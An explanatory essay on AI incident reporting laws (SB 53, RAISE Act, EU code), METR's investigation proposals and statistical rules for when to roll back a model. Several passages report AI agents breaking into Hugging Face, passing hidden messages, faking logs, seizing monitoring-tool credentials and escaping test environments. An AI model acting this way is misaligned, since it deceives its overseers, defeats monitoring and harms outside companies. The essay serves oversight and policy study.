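California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of very large ("frontier") AI models, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. Each month, they must update the person who made the report on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a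 quarter, they must also share reports and their responses with officers and directors, but not with anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing.

The law requires companies to offer this channel only to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's testers could not have used such a channel to report that GPT-4o felt slightly off. A company may accept vaguer concerns, but the law does not require it to.

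Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the legislature also narrowed the bill late in the process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes, which included removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. This gap matters because contractors run some of the tests in which models misbehave, as Irregular did for Meta.

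It is hard to tell how well the law works. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The state must produce its first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports in 2027. If they show very few reports, Edmondson's study is a reason not to assume that little went wrong.

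### Which incidents a company must report to the state

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
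- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Earlier drafts were broader, but according to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

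New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York brought the law closer to California's in March 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk says the two now have the same reporting criteria. The main differences are that New York's law has a shorter deadline and no whistleblower protections. According to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*, New York's earlier plan would have required companies to report potential risks of serious harm even before an incident.

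The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least the code's chapter on safety and security. A comparison by METR (2026), which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, lists the deadlines.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
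|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| What a company must report | The four kinds of incident above | The same four | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
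| Models not yet released | Covers internal use | Same criteria as SB 53 | May exempt research models |

Most of the weak signals in the AI cases would not meet any of these definitions. The next table applies the definitions to those cases as if they had been in force at the time.

| Signal | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o, April 2025 | No report | No report |
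| Complaints about Claude's answers, 2025 and 2026 | No report | No report |
| OpenAI agents' message board and network search, June 2026 | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No report, according to a California official | Possibly a serious cybersecurity breach |

The official was Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, who told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out three of the four categories. The fourth comes closer to applying than his answer suggests. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, although the outside investigators published their findings only after Snow had spoken. The exception for tests would not clearly apply, because the agents were being tested on hacking, not deception.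 OpenAI could still argue that breaking into one company to cheat on a test does not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, the developer makes that judgment first, when it decides whether to file a report.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an obvious interest in being right, but the criticism of SB 53's threshold does not depend on his statement.

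In Europe, the problem is that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that the rules may therefore not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach. The exclusion makes more sense for a small experiment that stays in a laboratory than for an agent that can leave it over the internet.

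In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal, described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), would cover conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Under this change, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the July break-in to the state, but probably not the 27 June alert, which was the best chance to prevent it. At the time of the alert, staff had seen agents moving around OpenAI's own network and had no evidence of an outside victim.

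In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure.

There are good reasons for a high legal threshold for reporting. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, so it has to know what the law requires, and no legislature could write a clear duty to report that a model seems odd. Even serious incidents are hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Weaker signals need a channel with a lower threshold and no penalty for what people report through it.

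### METR's proposal for logs and investigations

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic logs of incidents in which agents misbehave. It also proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, deeper investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal.

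Investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agent deceived people or cooperated with other copies, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and ask whether the company's planned remedy would address that cause.

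The same act can require different remedies depending on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on this kind of investigation, argues that one bad action is not enough to show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. The model may have had a harmless reason. A simple text filter might stop an agent that ran a forbidden command by mistake, but an agent that meant to get around the rule could rephrase the command. A company that misjudges the cause may install the filter and think it has solved the problem.

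METR wants investigators to have enough access to run the models, read complete records of the incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR, whose own investigators had six days at OpenAI, acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

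METR has already tried a version of the log. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the incidents came from public documents, private reports by companies and METR's own tests. METR rated how far each agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and what it had done to avoid detection. The private reports are encouraging because they show that companies will tell an outside body about misbehavior when it cannot fine them. But the 44 incidents are not a representative sample, and a company that appears often may have looked harder for incidents or shared more of them.

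METR's questions are mostly about the agents, so the answers might not show who at OpenAI saw the alert of 27 June or why the test continued. An investigator with permission to interview staff could ask, but only if the company allowed questions about its own decisions, which OpenAI did not do in August. Each log entry should also record who saw the event, what they thought it meant and what they decided, so that investigators can learn how organizations lose warnings.

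A log of AI misbehavior also needs protection from the AI. ASRS does not face this risk from pilots, who can leave things out of their own reports but cannot rewrite those of others. Constantin reports that in July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool that had raised an alert about agents' behavior. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security, because agents had started to cover up evidence.

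### Too many reports

A low threshold for reporting leads to trivial reports, and staff who read hundreds of them may miss an important one. Knight Capital's employees ignored 97 e-mails partly because nobody had separated useful messages from routine ones.

Sorting events before review can greatly reduce the number that people must read. In a hypothetical example, a company logs 2,000 events a month, 10 of them serious. A first check passes on 9 of the serious events and 5 percent of the harmless ones, so reviewers receive about 109 cases, few enough for a small team to read them all. Roughly one in 12 of these cases is serious, compared with one in 200 in the full log.

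The check still misses one serious event, so reviewers should also read a random selection of the rejected cases. Over time, this would show what kinds of event the check gets wrong. A full, searchable log could also have let one person see the scattered observations of OpenAI's staff. A rule that discards minor events at the start would lose this benefit.

### Retaliation

SB 53's protection is strong for the people it covers. An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation and award legal fees.

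SB 53's whistleblower protection depends on whom the employee tells. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem, but not to outside evaluators or journalists. The reason OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 is disputed, but in any case SB 53's whistleblower section would not protect a researcher for giving information to METR. A similar Illinois law takes effect in 2027, and METR's comparison suggests that one provision of the Illinois law may protect disclosures to the press or the public.

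Anonymity also works less well for weak signals than it seems to. If only four people tested a model, a detailed report about that test almost identifies its author, and a vague one is easy to dismiss. Anonymity also makes it harder for the recipient to ask questions, unless the channel lets both sides exchange messages. ASRS avoids this by collecting names and then removing them, but reporters have to trust whoever receives the reports. An AI company's own managers would find it hard to earn that trust.

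### Trade secrets

Reports of misbehavior can reveal how a company trains its models or how to break into its systems, so sharing them is risky even when the recipient is careful. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

SB 53 deals with this by keeping the reports out of public records and publishing only anonymized totals. That protects the companies, but a developer may then learn nothing from a rival's near miss, much as TWA's pilots learned nothing from United's. ASRS can publish detailed accounts because thousands of pilots might have written any one of them. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which one a detailed account came from.

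A trusted intermediary could still pass on the details that other developers need. It could have reported that agents used a package-installation service to exchange messages, which would have let other developers know what to check without revealing how OpenAI trained the agents. Companies would probably accept the risk of being identified more readily if they all had to contribute.

### Reports that nobody answers

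A channel can protect the reporter and keep information confidential but still achieve nothing. Keil and his colleagues call it the "deaf effect" when decision-makers hear bad news about a project and carry on regardless. A reply alone is not enough, since Miller and the OpenAI employees all received one.

SB 53's monthly update usefully counters the feeling of futility that Milliken and her colleagues found. But the law sets no deadline for the company's investigation and does not require anyone to explain a decision to do nothing. A company could apparently comply by writing every month that its investigation continues. The quarterly report to directors makes that more embarrassing if they read it and ask why a case is still open.

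People outside the company have even less assurance of an answer. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only developers' reports and "may" review the others.

Companies could show that their channels work without revealing what people report by publishing how many concerns they received in a year, how long the typical one waited for a decision, and how many led to a change. A company could improve these figures by closing cases too quickly, so an outside auditor would need to read a sample of the closed ones. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but these will check whether developers followed the required procedures, not whether their models are safe. Under such a mandate, an auditor could reasonably examine how a company handled reports if its published safety framework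 promised a deadline.

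## How strong a signal must be to justify a rollback

A working reporting channel will bring in many weak signals, most of which will turn out to be harmless, and somebody has to decide which ones justify a rollback. The strength of evidence needed depends on the downsides of a rollback and how much harm it could prevent. For a serious fault, even weak evidence can be enough.

### The basic rule

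Suppose a rollback costs R, including engineers' time and the improvements that users lose. If the new version has a serious fault, leaving it in place will cause a loss L that a rollback would prevent. If the probability of such a fault is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. The company should therefore roll back when p × L is greater than R, or:

p > R / L

Weather forecasters use the same rule to decide when a warning is worthwhile. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates it with Aesop's fable. The paper estimates that six villagers lose $60 of work by running to help for an hour, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though up to 90 percent of his alarms could then be false.

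The rule holds only if the earlier version is safe and still works with the systems around it. Knight Capital's old code no longer worked with those systems, so its rollback spread the fault. The earlier version that OpenAI restored after its April 2025 update was also rather flattering, so the rollback removed only part of the problem. If a rollback prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 2R/L. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain small loss with the same average, so a company should use a lower threshold for a loss it could not survive.

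### Why a tester's unease can be enough

In an invented example, 2 percent of a company's updates are seriously faulty. Testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the faulty updates and 10 percent of the sound ones. In 1,000 updates, this gives:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers uneasy | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Testers not uneasy | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The testers' unease raises the probability of a fault from 2 percent to about 11 percent (12 out of 110). If R/L is 5 percent, the company should roll back, although 98 of the 110 rollbacks will be unnecessary.

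Rolling back whenever testers are uneasy still does less harm than never rolling back. Suppose a rollback does 1 unit of harm and an uncorrected fault does 20. Under this policy, the rollbacks do 110 units of harm and the eight faults the testers miss do 160, for a total of 270. Never rolling back does 400. A manager who reviewed only the rollbacks would see that nine in every ten were mistakes and might conclude that the testers were too nervous.

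The same reasoning gives the minimum strength of a signal. If b is the proportion of updates that are faulty (the base rate), a rollback is justified when:

(chance of the signal if faulty) / (chance if sound) > [R / (L − R)] × [(1 − b) / b]

With these numbers, a signal needs to be only about 2.6 times as common among faulty updates as among sound ones to justify a rollback, and the testers' unease is six times as common. The forum post *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off* similarly finds that once someone knows how a signal behaves with and without a fault, the best threshold depends only on the base rate and the ratio of the costs.

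Statistical significance is a poor substitute for this calculation because it is judged without considering how much harm either mistake would do. By convention, a result is significant if it would occur less than 5 percent of the time when nothing is wrong. The testers are uneasy about 10 percent of sound updates, so their unease would fail that test, even though a rollback is the better choice.

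### When people stop responding to alarms

False alarms may lead people to stop acting on warnings, which the basic rule leaves out. Roulston and Smith modeled this by assuming that people obey a larger share of warnings if forecasters issue them only at high probabilities. In the simplest version, all forecast probabilities are equally common and protection is very cheap. The basic rule would then put the threshold for issuing a warning near zero, but the best threshold in their model is about 58 percent. Britain's Met Office used 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather.

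However, if people are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, raising the threshold reduces costs by less than 5 percent, because people ignore most warnings anyway. Roulston and Smith also assumed a relationship between false alarms and how often people obey warnings, and they acknowledge that researchers understand this relationship poorly.

This effect should matter less if one person can order a rollback, since nobody else has to believe the warning. But tired engineers may eventually weaken the rule, as Uber did when it made its cars wait a second before braking hard. To fix this, Roulston and Smith propose that forecasters report honest probabilities and let others decide what to do. A tester could likewise report a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault without arguing that the company should stop the release.

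### One objector or a majority

Suppose five reviewers examine each update independently. Each has a 0.4 probability of noticing a serious fault and a 0.05 probability of raising a false alarm about a sound update. The results depend heavily on how many must object before the company stops the release. The last column uses the earlier base rate and costs, and assumes that stopping a release costs as much as a rollback.

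| Objections needed | Faults caught | False alarms on sound updates | Cost per 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 23% | 271 |
| 2 | 66% | 2.3% | 170 |
| 3 (a majority) | 32% | 0.1% | 281 |
| 5 (everyone) | 1% | Almost none | 396 |

A majority rule misses two-thirds of the faults because each reviewer misses most of them. Given these levels of harm, requiring two objections works best. Letting one person stop the release becomes best when a fault does more than about 40 times as much harm as a stop, and a majority rule becomes best when a fault does less than about four times as much.

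*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organization's structure affects the errors it makes in choosing projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve it. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

A hierarchy's effect on safety depends on whether releases or warnings need approval. If every reviewer must approve a release, a single objection stops it, so the hierarchy catches most faults. If every manager in a chain must endorse a warning before anyone acts, the hierarchy filters out warnings. With five managers who each independently recognize 40 percent of real faults, only about 1 percent of good warnings would get through.

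Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees and asked how much consensus a committee should require. They also accounted for the work each evaluation takes. Five reviewers take about five times as much work as one, so a company should add reviewers only while each prevents enough harm to justify the effort.

Five reviewers are also worth less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, they would catch 40 percent of faults with 5 percent false alarms under any voting rule, the same as a single reviewer. If they always agreed on half of the updates and judged the rest independently, requiring only one objection would catch 66 percent of faults with 14 percent false alarms. Requiring two objections would still be best, but the cost would rise from 170 to about 234.

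Reviewers' judgments can become correlated when they use the same test questions, or when the first to speak offers an innocent explanation that the others accept. A company can reduce this by giving reviewers different tasks and having them record their opinions before they discuss the update. It should also be careful not to count five complaints as five pieces of evidence if four people were repeating the first.

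### Acting now or testing first

The basic rule compares an immediate rollback with doing nothing, but a company can often run another test first. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori) extends the forecasters' rule to cover this choice.

Suppose a one-day test would show for certain whether the update in the earlier example is faulty. Rolling back immediately means a loss of 1 unit. If 5 percent of the total loss from the fault would occur during that day, waiting is better. Its expected loss is only about 0.22 units, because there is an 11 percent chance that the fault is real, in which case the company loses 1 unit during the test and another from the rollback. But if more than about 40 percent of the total loss would occur on the first day, the company should roll back first and test afterwards.

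Knight Capital was losing money too fast to investigate while trading continued, whereas the harm from a mildly flattering chatbot builds up more slowly. Before release, waiting exposes no users to the fault, and the delay is the company's only loss. So when testers feel uneasy about a model before launch, as OpenAI's did about GPT-4o, extra testing is a better response than launching immediately.

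### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

After release, a company may check for problems every day or even after every conversation, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5 percent false alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Checks on a growing body of data overlap, so the risk of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would if each check used separate data, but it keeps rising. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) simulated someone who watches an experiment continuously and stops as soon as the result looks significant. By 10,000 observations, the false alarm rate was more than twice the intended rate. In theory it reaches 100 percent if the person watches forever. They also include the dashboard of a real test, which at one point showed a difference with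 more than 95 percent confidence even though both groups got the same version of a web page.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to check evidence as it arrives without this problem. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the idea to work for the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Wald published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). A company could apply it to a new model as follows:

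1. It chooses two possibilities to compare, such as a sound model that gives bad answers 5 percent of the time and a faulty one that does so 15 percent of the time.
2. After each answer, it divides the probability of all the results so far if the model is faulty by their probability if the model is sound.
3. It declares a fault if this ratio reaches an upper boundary and declares the model sound if the ratio reaches a lower one. Otherwise it tests another answer.

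The boundaries depend on the error rates that the company will accept:

upper boundary ≈ (1 − miss rate) / false alarm rate

lower boundary ≈ miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

With a 20 percent miss rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the boundaries are 16 for declaring a fault and about 0.21 for declaring the model sound. Each bad answer multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 (0.15/0.05), and each good one multiplies it by about 0.89 (0.85/0.95). Three bad answers at the start bring the ratio to 27, which is above the upper boundary, and fifteen good answers at the start bring it below the lower one.

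By the usual approximations, this test needs about 27 answers on average, compared with about 43 for a test whose sample size is fixed in advance. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald left the choice of error rates to the investigator. A company can therefore accept more false alarms when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm.

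### Watching for a fault that starts later

Wald's test ends when it reaches a boundary, but a deployed system can work for months and then break. The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps running. It adds up small departures from normal:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − k)

Here x could be the number of complaints above the daily average, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the daily fluctuation. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. The company investigates when S passes a limit h. Because S never falls below zero, a long run of good days cannot cancel out the complaints caused by a later fault.

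With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation adds an average of 0.5 a day to the chart's running total and causes an alarm after about 10 days. If nothing changes and the daily figures are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 900 days. A simpler rule that raises an alarm only when a single day's complaints are more than three standard deviations above average would take about 44 days to detect the same rise and would cause a false alarm about every 740 days. The chart does better because it accumulates evidence that is too weak to justify an alarm on any one day.

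### Tests that stay valid however often people look

A/B tests need a different approach because nobody knows in advance how large an effect to expect. Johari and his colleagues handled this by averaging Wald's ratio over many possible effect sizes. Their method is one of a family of "always-valid" tests, whose false alarm rate stays within the chosen limit no matter when someone stops the experiment.

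A betting example shows why this works. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has. If nothing has changed, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the game lasts. An alarm set to go off at $20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever going off when nothing has changed.

This flexibility can require more data. Johari and colleagues compared their method with conventional tests on more than 40,000 experiments from a commercial platform. The always-valid test sometimes needed two or three times as many observations when the conventional test was planned with the correct effect size, but it usually finished much sooner when that estimate was off by 30 to 50 percent. Johari and both colleagues had worked for or advised Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, but Adobe later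 adopted a similar method, described in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023).

The R/L rule can also work with repeated checking because it uses the probability of a fault given all the evidence so far. Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, proved that tests of this type remain valid under continuous monitoring if they use proper stopping rules. According to *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), if people act only when the odds of a real effect exceed K to 1, at most 1/(K + 1) of their actions will be mistaken. At an R/L of 5 percent, K is 1/19, so up to 95 percent of rollbacks could be unnecessary. This limit is high because the threshold is low, and checking more often does not raise it. But the limit holds only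 if the starting base rate is right.

### Monitoring deployed language models

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adapts these methods to language models. It proposes scoring each interaction, for example on whether the answer was reliable, and looking for lasting changes in the scores. An alarm could lead to a human review or the suspension of one feature, which would be less disruptive than a full rollback and so require less evidence. Xie also points out that interactions depend on one another, because users adapt to earlier answers. A company that sets its alarm limits as if interactions were independent may get many more false alarms than it planned for.

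Companies often use a second AI model, called a judge, to score the first one's answers. A common way to check whether the judge has changed is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new observation. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that this method raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the trials in which nothing changed. An always-valid test, which accounts for repeated checking, raised one in 3 percent of trials on the same data.

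A change in the judge can also make a healthy product look worse. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already rated and having the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Since the answers stay the same, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 such answers, the method never identified the product as the cause in 60 simulated trials where only the judge had changed. With 50 answers that the judge rescored less often, it did so 48 times, and a company acting on those results would have rolled back a sound model.

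Li also found that a decline confined to one topic disappeared in the overall score, much as Anthropic's routing bug did in company-wide averages. Monitoring each topic separately revealed it. But every additional measurement is another chance for a false alarm, so Li had to require stronger evidence from each measurement.

Outside researchers have also tried to detect model changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 language-model services for more than four months and compared the probabilities the models gave to possible next words. They had no independent record of when the models changed, so they reported a change only if the result was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. This strict threshold made false alarms unlikely, but they probably missed smaller changes.

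A similar approach can apply to a single task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a second model to score each step of a run and raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that the run will fail. Ending one run usually causes little disruption, so a company could act on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw the whole model.

A monitor that rarely raises false alarms can still miss most real problems. In one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the best detector caught only 6.7 percent of changes when the researchers limited false alarms to 5 percent. Raising alarms at random would have caught about 5 percent, so the lack of an alarm from such a monitor is almost no evidence that a model is sound.

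### Where the calculation fails

The base rate is often unknown, and a short record of success is weak evidence of what it is. Five updates without a serious fault are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true fault rate as high as 45 percent. In the earlier example, a rollback is worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.9 percent of updates are faulty. A company would need more than 340 updates in a row without a serious fault to be 95 percent confident that its rate is that low. Not knowing the base rate is therefore a weak argument for ignoring uneasy testers when a fault would do a lot of damage.

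The baseline can also move. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes alarm limits that stay fixed after an initial period and others that the monitor keeps recalculating from recent data. Recalculated limits suit a system whose normal behavior changes over time, but if quality declines slowly enough, the limits decline with it and no alarm goes off. This is an automated version of what happened with the shuttle's O-rings. Keeping a fixed limit alongside the moving one would reveal the decline.

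Some losses, such as a user's mental health crisis, have no agreed price. A company can instead ask how large the loss would have to be to justify a rollback. If the probability of a fault is 11 percent, the loss would have to be at least about nine times the cost of the rollback. People who cannot agree on an exact price may still agree that the harm would be worse than that.

The company also has to count other people's losses. If a fault would cause 20 times as much loss as a rollback, but only a quarter of the loss from the fault would fall on the company, a company that counts only its own losses will roll back at a 20 percent chance of a fault instead of 5 percent. In the earlier example, it would keep the update even though a rollback would be better for everyone taken together. The companies that OpenAI's agents attacked in 2026 had no say in how much evidence OpenAI needed before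 stopping its tests.

The hardest case is a fault that nobody thought to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a narrow measurement detects an expected change quickly but may miss others, while a broad one is less sensitive to each change. The paper's monitor continually updates an estimate of what has changed and tests it by betting on the next observation. On notes written by an AI system at a San Francisco hospital before and after a known update, it detected the change much faster than monitors with fixed measurements.

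Doctors generally thought that update had improved the notes, so an automatic rollback would have been a mistake. Zhou and colleagues conclude that experts still have to interpret the results. Experienced testers can also notice unexpected faults, but a company needs to know how often their unease has been justified. It will not find out if it withdraws every version they dislike and never examines those versions again, so it should keep testing some of them offline after the rollback and record which ones were faulty.

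## Rules that stop a system without general agreement

A company can have enough evidence to justify rolling back a system and still leave it running while its staff argue about the evidence. Some industries avoid this by deciding in advance what will stop the work. They may give one person stop authority, the power to halt a system without anyone else's consent. They may set a stopping threshold, a condition that halts or rolls back the system when met. Or they may leave the decision to a body independent of the people doing the work. Car factories, internet services and clinical trials each offer a well-documented example.

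### One person: Toyota's andon cord

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line who sees a problem can pull a cord, or in some plants press a button. An andon is a Japanese lantern, and the pull lights up the worker's station on an overhead board. Jeffrey Liker describes what happens next in *The Toyota Way* (2004):

1. The light turns yellow, and the line keeps moving.
2. A team leader comes to the station. On a line that makes a car every minute, the leader has about 15 to 30 seconds before the car reaches the next station.
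3. If the leader can fix the problem in that time, or sees that it can wait until the next station, he or she cancels the alarm.
4. Otherwise the light turns red and that segment of the line stops automatically.
5. Buffers of seven to ten cars between segments let the rest of the factory keep working for several minutes.

The team then looks for the cause so that the problem does not return. A pull starts a countdown, and the line stops unless someone finds a reason to let it continue. By contrast, OpenAI's agent test of 27 June 2026 continued unless someone decided to stop it.

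Most pulls of the cord cause little disruption. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reports that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Toyota can respond to very weak signals because doing so usually takes less than a minute of a team leader's time.

The best evidence that the approach works comes from a factory in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982 and reopened it in 1984 as a joint venture with Toyota, using Toyota's methods and many of the same workers. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos counted 45 assembly defects per 100 cars there, the same as at a Toyota factory in Japan, and 130 at a General Motors factory in Massachusetts. But Toyota also changed the training, the teams and the relationship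 with the union, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the cord.

People who have the authority to stop work may still not use it. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop unsafe work. On 20 April 2010, a pressure test gave abnormal readings, but the people in charge accepted a harmless explanation and nobody stopped the job. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. A worker who stopped the rig would have interrupted an operation that cost roughly $1 million a day, and no team leader would have arrived within seconds to share the decision.

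### A measured limit: Google's error budgets

Developers want to release new features quickly, while the engineers who keep a service running want fewer changes. Google settles this argument with an error budget, the amount of failure that a service may have in a given period. If the target is for 99.9 percent of requests to succeed over four weeks, the budget is 0.1 percent, which is equivalent to a complete outage of:

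0.001 × 28 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes ≈ 40 minutes

Google's engineers published a sample policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018). Once a service has used up its budget for the previous four weeks, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. The team must also hold a postmortem for any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

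Automatic rollback works faster. A new version first goes to a small canary group, and software compares its error rate with the old version's. If the new version is worse by more than a set amount, the software restores the old one. Suppose a new version fails on 20 percent of requests and the rollback takes ten minutes. The fault would use 0.25 percent of the 40-minute budget if the new version handled 5 percent of traffic, and 5 percent of the budget if it handled all traffic.

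Google's engineers attribute about 70 percent of outages to changes in a running system, which is a good reason to freeze or undo changes first. The figure comes from Google's own experience, and nobody has run a controlled test of error budgets.

Canary releases can also miss faults in code that does not run during the rollout. According to Google's report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025, the company had released the faulty code region by region, but the code did not run until a later policy change triggered it. That change spread worldwide within seconds, and the software crashed. Engineers turned off the faulty code within about 40 minutes, using a switch they had already built, although one large region took longer to recover.

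An error budget also works only if the service can detect errors. When GPT-4o flattered a user in April 2025, a server would have logged the request as successful.

### An independent body: monitoring boards in clinical trials

In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug. A data monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result, sees the outcomes for each group at planned intervals. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop.

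The board and the investigators normally agree on boundaries beforehand. Because repeated checks produce false alarms, these boundaries are stricter than an ordinary significance test. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used set in 1979. For five equally spaced checks and an overall false alarm rate of 5 percent, it requires:

| Check | Difference needed, in standard errors | Chance of so large a difference if the drug has no effect |
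|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 3.23 | About 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 2.63 | About 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 2.28 | About 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 2.04 | About 1 in 24 |

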